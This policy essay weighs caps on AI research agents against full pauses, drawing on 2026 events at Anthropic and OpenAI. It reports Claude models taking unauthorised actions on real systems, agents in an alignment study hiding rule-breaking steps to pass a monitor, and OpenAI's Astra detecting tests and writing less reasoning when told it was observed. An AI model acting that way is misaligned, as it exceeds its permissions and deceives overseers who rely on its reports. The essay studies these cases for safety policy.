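Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites three cases, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for testing, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. A few days after the disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

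After Claude took unauthorized actions, Anthropic paused outside tests of hacking ability on its unreleased models, and briefly paused its in-house tests too, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). For several weeks, it also stopped training those models in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that some of the high-risk environments still needed manual review or better monitoring tools.

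*Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that the pause in training environments mattered more than the pause in testing and plausibly set Anthropic back much more. That seems right for speed, but the pause in testing also had a safety downside, because Anthropic learned less about its models' hacking ability during it.

Neither measure limited how many agents Anthropic's researchers could use or what tasks they could assign. A researcher could still have an agent write code for the next model or analyse old results while the riskier training environments were not in use. The pause therefore restricted how Anthropic trained its models and affected its research agents only indirectly.

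### Anthropic's delay to its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January.

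According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others were following, including some senior technical leaders. The company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

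Moving these people probably slows capability research, but it doesn't cap the agents' autonomy. Those who remain could give Claude more work to make up for missing colleagues, which might even raise the share of research that agents lead. A company that wanted people to keep up with its agents would have to watch for this.

Two other steps relate more directly to agents. The Straits Times reported a delay to the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Some researchers presumably had to work with an older model in the meantime, as they would during a waiting period. Neither the length of the delay nor the number of people it affected is public. Mathur also reports that before Anthropic uses a significant algorithmic advance in training, it now assesses whether the advance is safe and whether people can monitor the resulting models. This check comes between an experiment and a core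 training run, so agents can keep producing ideas, but the check might keep an idea that makes a model's reasoning unreadable out of the next model.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the setbacks to internal and commercial launches "costly delays". Delaying only the general release needn't slow research, because staff can still use the model. It could even speed research up for a while by leaving more chips for internal work, though in the longer run lost sales would leave less money for chips.

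The pretraining delay shouldn't slow research by a full six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continues inside Anthropic. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that this research would make up for only some of the delay.

If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling about 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimated, the run that starts in January would need roughly 10% less compute than the November run. Anthropic would start six weeks late but with a slightly better method. The real saving is probably smaller, because Anthropic has moved staff away from this research.

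The chips also have other uses. StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a commenter asked whether the pause was meaningful. The commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining several models and already planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training. Another commenter pointed to the staff transfers as evidence that the company was making a real sacrifice. The transfers are good evidence that priorities changed, but they don't show what the chips were used for.

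### Why nobody knows how much speed the companies lost

No one can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved if it had started pretraining in November, so the effect of its delay is hard to measure. The company also changed its staffing, security and rules for new models at about the same time, so even a clear slowdown in the improvement of its test scores would have several possible causes.

OpenAI is a poor substitute for that missing company because it had its own pauses in the summer and autumn and uses different models and amounts of compute. If the two companies had stayed level, both might have slowed equally, or neither might have slowed.

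METR's study can't answer the question either. It overlapped with the hold on some of the risky training environments, but a few weeks of restricted training would hardly change a yearly average. The study also ended before the pretraining delay began.

Outsiders can't check the length of that delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to a new frontier base model. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even this critic believes the company delayed something.

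Product launch dates are public, but they reflect a slowdown only after a delay, because a company finishes training a model well before it releases it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, so customers saw little sign of a slowdown. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* notes that Fable 5.1, which came out around the time Anthropic disclosed its August pause, had probably finished training long before. By the same reasoning, the January delay would affect launches only later in 2027, when its effect would be hard to separate from those of other events.

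OpenAI may already have better evidence than it has published. After the July shutdown, it let workloads resume one at a time, so for some weeks only some teams were running. It could compare what those teams produced in that period with what the teams still waiting produced. The comparison would be imperfect because OpenAI chose the order and prioritized safety work. Next time, it could randomize the order among workloads of equal risk and record what each team completed.

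### What the companies have promised in writing

The companies decided on nearly all of these restrictions at the time, and few followed from a written rule. Altman has conceded that the older safety policies, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, covered the deployment of finished models but not what happens during development, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026).

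Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Anthropic rolled back this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The commitment was never as firm as it sounded, because Anthropic could always have revised it. Nine months after the rollback, the company delayed its next model anyway.

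GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, once AI can automate research to a certain level, the February version of the policy requires Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of what it intends to achieve in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these goals as "no hard commitments". The company disclosed in November that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated research, so this part of the policy is no longer hypothetical. It doesn't require Anthropic to limit how many agents it runs or what they may start.

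The policy also commits Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. If a new model finishes training every six weeks, two to four models could arrive between reports. Outsiders can learn from the reports how fast research is moving, but the reports come too rarely to control which model the agents use from week to week.

As thezvi notes, Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's frontier AI law. Anyone who wanted to make a cap enforceable would need to know which of the two documents it belonged in.

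OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a stricter rule for a more distant threshold. Under the April 2025 version, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it can fully automate AI research, or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which would be closer to a full pause than to a cap. METR estimates that Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, well below the fivefold speed-up.

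Astra gives some idea of what happens when a model reaches a Critical level, though in hacking rather than self-improvement. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release and required stronger safeguards, while smaller-scale work continued. The restrictions of 7 August are the one clear case of a written threshold leading to limits on a model inside the company.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework extends safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. A review could keep a new model out of research until someone had made a safety case for using it, but it sets no limit on what the model's agents may do afterwards.

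None of these versions requires a cap on research agents. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework to cover training as well as deployment, and a cap would fit naturally in that revision. The company already requires staff to pause an agent's activity unless they can explain an alarm within 30 minutes, which is a working example of such a limit.

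## When is a cap a better choice than a full pause?

A cap is better than a full pause if a company would notice danger in advance and has a good use for the time it gains. A full pause is safer if the danger could arrive soon and without warning, though the company gives up more at the start. OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their research in 2026 and continued the rest, but some critics think they should have stopped completely.

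Most people in this debate use "pause" to mean a halt to all work on more capable models, including work people do without AI. This is stricter than halting only AI-driven work.

### Slowing the car or stopping it

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies couldn't. So his case depends mostly on the belief about safety, since the other two reasons wouldn't be enough for him to continue without it.

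Häggström thinks that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do. He compares the AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. He first understood Amodei to be proposing to slow to about 50 km/h, but after reading the November essay he revised that to 85.

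If the edge is a kilometre ahead, the car reaches it in 40 seconds at 90 km/h, 42 seconds at 85 and 72 seconds at 50. Driving slowly saves the driver only if he can see the edge in time to brake. Amodei thinks researchers can learn to recognise the danger from AI by studying current models. In September he argued that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making models behave as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

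But in the same essay, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right about the timing, companies would have to slow research enough to stretch those months into years, but a 14-day wait slows it by only a few per cent.

### Stopping alone

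In November 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander criticised a position he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). Under SURA, companies that take the risk seriously must stop even if they expect others to keep racing. Their employees should quit, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress without waiting for others.

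Alexander doesn't object to pausing as such. In March, he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* that it was reasonable to ask each company to stop if all the others do, though he thought this very unlikely to happen. A few weeks later, in *Open Thread 427*, he complained that the debate had mostly failed to get past the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral.

He objects to stopping alone because of what would happen if a global pause never came. The world would then depend on what he calls Plan C. Under this plan, as Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, companies that care about alignment race ahead of the others. Just before AI becomes dangerously capable, they pause together and work only on safety, then release their model at the last moment before the others catch up. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, Alexander gives a really good version of this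 plan at least a 90% chance of working.

A careful company can't carry out Plan C if it has left the race, or if its cap is so strict that it loses its lead. Taken literally, the plan rules out caps until the end, because companies should save their whole lead for the final pause and a cap uses up some of it early.

Slowing down early may be worth losing some of a lead. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers advice organisation, points out that a company that pauses for a month today loses about a month of progress, but the same pause could set it back several months once a rival's AI does all the research. A six-month lead at today's pace would last only two months if rivals worked three times as fast. To use their lead later, careful companies would also have to recognise the dangerous point just before they reached it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Alexander he found it "extremely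 wild" to expect to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objects to Plan C mainly on moral grounds. Alexander once argued that debate is better than violence because it favours people who are right, while violence works equally well for anybody. Buterin thinks Plan C abandons this principle, because any company that considers itself the careful one can justify racing in the same way. His objection mostly doesn't apply to a cap, since everyone would be safer if every company adopted one, and nobody would have to decide which company was the good one. Buterin says he has only "medium confidence" in his view.

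Mowshowitz thinks a company needs a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone, and he rejects the excuse that somebody else would build it anyway. But he accepts that a global pause probably won't happen, and that SURA would hurt Plan C if carried out in full. He expects moderate versions to help even Plan C, partly because employees who quit and speak out make others aware of the risk. This puts him closer to Alexander than the title of his post suggests. Alexander's objection would be much weaker if rivals agreed to stop too.

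### Control over the next model

In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball calls it a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors, and he would support laws worldwide to keep people in control "not just in name but in actual fact". But he opposes a ban on using AI to make better AI. He compares the fear of all such use to the climate movement's shift, as he sees it, from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general.

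His argument supports some caps better than others. Requiring people to decide whether to start a large training run helps keep them in control of the next model. Limiting the number of agents reduces AI help without putting anybody in charge, so it looks more like the kind of rule he objects to.

Ball concedes that AI-assisted research could make the best models more dangerous in fields such as biomedicine and chemistry. He would still allow it, because the same abilities could produce new medicines and materials. He prefers evaluators inside the companies, published incident reports and audits. But slower progress would only delay the medicines, though people would die because of the delay, whereas nobody could undo a large enough catastrophe.

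Ball's better argument is that every frontier company relies on AI for its safety work. AI monitors agents, strengthens internal security and helps with alignment research. Without AI, he writes, the path to safe AI would be much harder and perhaps impossible.

### What safety research could lose

Some of the best evidence for that argument comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In the study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to stop ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored).

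Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. A monitor then checked the code and rejected any method that used the test data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, and all five agents could see the score before they tried again.

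The score for each test was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the training had closed:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 40% to 85%, for example, has closed 45 of the missing 60 points, or 75% of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean across the tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. Chen and colleagues also excluded any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

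According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. They also improved behaviour on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, Claude's best method closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. These figures exaggerate Claude's advantage because they compare the best of more than 150 attempts with the average of six. Claude's method was only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers also couldn't revise their proposals after seeing a result, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

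The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips they used for training, while one researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200.

Anthropic then tried the approach on a much larger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The method needed only a little over 2,000 training examples. But Anthropic measured only the ten behaviours that Sonnet was trying to fix, and didn't check whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

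A pause that stopped every research agent would end this work, and people probably couldn't take over much of it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the earlier Anthropic trial on weak supervisors, reports that promising directions far outnumber the researchers available to pursue them.

However, a pause doesn't have to stop it. Opus 4.8 and the small models it trained already existed, so a company could stop building more capable models and keep Opus 4.8 working on safety for years. The company couldn't use better models as safety researchers or study any new problems those models have. That loss may be small for a year or two if current models are as informative as Amodei thinks. So this study is a good argument against a pause that stops all research agents, but a weak one if the pause exempts safety research.

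It's also unclear how far people can trust safety research done by AI. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such research will contain errors nobody detects. If people train agents to satisfy reviewers, the mistakes that remain will mostly be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes unlike human ones, or use arguments people can't evaluate. Copies of one model share the same training, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people.

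The August study had some of these problems. A monitor found cheating in 39 of about 1,600 agent records, and some of those agents had hidden a rule-breaking step to get their method past the automated review. Chen and colleagues could deal with this because they had chosen behaviours with good tests. When the agents trained against only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Agents would presumably do worse on a failure that nobody has a test for, and more capable models may well have such failures.

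In *The Curve Bends You*, Mowshowitz calls having AI solve alignment close to the worst possible plan, since each model could pass its mistakes on to the next. But agents can be useful without solving the whole problem. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using them to test oversight methods and look for evidence of danger. That work would help developers see the danger that Häggström compares to an edge hidden from a driver by fog.

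### When safety research also improves capabilities

Both a waiting period and a full pause could exempt safety research, but some of that research also makes models more capable, as Ball notes of alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). A model that invents fewer facts is both safer and better at research. A model that has stopped reward hacking may learn more from reinforcement learning, because it can no longer earn the reward without doing the task.

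The tools can also serve both safety and capability research. Anthropic has published the code for the August study, and if somebody replaced the study's safety tests with maths tests, the same five agents would be doing capability research.

The trial on weak supervisors is a harder case. If a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a company can align models whose work people can't check. It could also use the method to make models more capable by training them on tasks people can't grade. Members of a committee could disagree about which use matters more.

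Even a small overlap between safety and capability research could matter during a pause. Roughly 94% of Anthropic's research compute goes to work other than safety. If the company moved all of that compute to safety and a tenth of the new safety work also improved capabilities, it would still be doing roughly a tenth as much capability research as before, or about half as much if half the work did.

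A company could instead restrict how the results are used. Agents could study weak supervision, but nobody could use the resulting methods to train a more capable model until the pause ended. This would remove most of the reason to label capability research as safety research. But the company could still accumulate useful methods, so progress might jump when the pause ended. An evaluator could limit the jump by having the company introduce the methods into training one at a time.

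A few people would drop the exemption altogether. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who is about to join Harvard's school of government, supports a pause and told Shapira, in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, that he would also halt alignment research for superintelligent systems. He worries less about AI escaping control than about a handful of companies having extremely powerful AI that does what they want, a danger he thinks successful alignment research could make worse. This is a serious argument about who should control AI, but it doesn't address the concerns of people who mainly fear that nobody will be able to control it.

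### If the danger comes early

Because the delay from a cap builds up gradually, a cap gains little if the danger is close. Suppose a cap cuts the pace of research by 20%, about as much as the 60-day wait did in the earlier example, and a pause that starts in time stops all research for six months:

| Months until the danger at full speed | Delay from the cap | Delay from the pause |
|---|---|---|
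| 36 | 9 months | 6 months |
| 24 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 12 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 6 | 6 weeks | 6 months |
| 2 | 2 weeks | 6 months |

The cap does better than the full pause only if the danger is more than two years away. If the danger is two months away, the cap would have to cut the pace by 75% to do as well as the pause, and few people would call that a modest limit.

Halting only AI-driven work would gain less than the table shows. Based on METR's central figures, Anthropic would keep about 60% of its pace without AI's contribution, so a six-month halt would put it about two and a half months behind where it would otherwise have been.

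The pause does more harm than the cap if the danger turns out to be distant or small. After a year under the cap, the company is about two and a half months behind where it would have been, and it can drop the cap if the evidence is reassuring. The company that paused is six months behind by then, and any medicines that depended on its next model are delayed by the same amount.

A pause with no exceptions is fairly easy to define, because it can forbid all training of new frontier models. If it exempts safety research, somebody has to make difficult judgements about what research is for, as they would under a waiting period. Limits on agents and training runs are also awkward to define, but they needn't depend on the purpose of the research.

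Once a company enforces caps, it can tighten them by changing settings. It can lengthen a 14-day wait to 60 days, or lower a limit of 30,000 agents to 10,000. A company with no caps has to build those controls in a hurry or shut down a service that everybody uses, as OpenAI did in July. The settings are just as easy to loosen, and a company may want to loosen them most when research is going fastest.

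### Stopping at a level of capability

A company could also keep developing its models until they reach an agreed level of capability, then stop until it can show that going further is safe. 80,000 Hours compares this to a skyscraper whose builders must prove it is sound before they add more floors. The company would lose almost no time if it could prove its model safe immediately, but would wait years if a problem took that long to fix.

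*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and colleagues, proposes a milder response. It recommends first specifying when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, then giving any company that crosses such a threshold incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This costs less than a pause because the company's chips and staff would stay busy.

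They aren't certain that slowing AI is worth the downsides, so for now they recommend preparations that would be useful either way. One of their criteria is that a policy should target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm. A flat limit on the number of agents wouldn't meet that criterion, because it would also restrict harmless research.

Thresholds depend on good tests, and 80,000 Hours doubts that the tests are good enough. About half the time, OpenAI's Astra could tell that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A threshold may also come too late, because a model that reaches it already exists and somebody could steal it.

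Jakub Pachocki's proposal of 22 November tries to avoid some of these problems by using perplexity, which depends on how well a model predicts text. OpenAI tracks its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the test text, and each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values are better. OpenAI measures this on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists what models could do at each level. The middle column converts the values to a typical (geometric mean) probability, assuming natural logarithms:

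| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | New abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing maths problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a value they won't go below until they can understand and monitor AI much better. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

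A perplexity limit restricts the result of research, regardless of how much of the work agents do. OpenAI attributes its rapid pretraining progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. A cap on agents would therefore have left most of that progress unaffected, while a perplexity limit could have stopped it. A company can also measure perplexity during pretraining, before giving the model tools.

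But such a limit could also miss a lot of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of the progress in between came from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't measure. A limit set in 2023 at slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed most of that progress.

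Choosing where to set the limit is also difficult. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level, and Pachocki doesn't know what will appear near 0.7. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that he also expects small improvements to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the best possible prediction. If he is right, limits set at equal intervals would allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

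Microsoft has shown that companies can compare values if they use the same test data and divide text into tokens in the same way. It reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Pachocki set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that nobody has specified the milestone or who would verify it. The proposal can't replace a cap until somebody specifies both.

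### From a cap to a pause

A company could use a cap as the first stage of a pause. It might start by keeping each new model out of capability research for 14 days, extend the wait to 90 days if AI tripled the pace of research, and stop training more capable models if evaluators could no longer tell whether the newest one was safe. The software that enforces the 14-day wait would help with the last stage because it can also keep a model out of capability research indefinitely.

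A cap would suit people who disagree about how close the danger is, if they can agree on what evidence would change their minds. Even Plan C ends in a pause, and Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. Häggström would still object that the evidence may not arrive in time, just as a driver in fog may not see the edge before reaching it.

Critics also worry that a cap would reassure people without making them safer. About two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours. If a short waiting period looked like a solution, some of them might stop asking for stricter rules. Fist and colleagues worry instead that, without preparation, a backlash could lead to badly designed measures such as broad bans on data centres. A modest cap might weaken the pressure for both good and bad rules, but nobody has measured either effect.

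A cap can also delay dangerous models without making them much safer. The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to match the possible acceleration in pretraining. If a cap slows safety research as much as capability research, safety research will be just as far behind when a dangerous model arrives as it would have been without the cap. To avoid this, the cap has to slow capability research more than safety research, either by exempting safety work or by moving people and chips to it.

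Outsiders could check whether the cap is just empty reassurance by asking the company which experiments, training runs or models the cap delayed, and what staff learned in the meantime. They would also need reason to believe that the later stages will happen. Anthropic dropped its written commitment to pause in February 2026, so a company probably shouldn't have sole power to change the conditions for its own pause.
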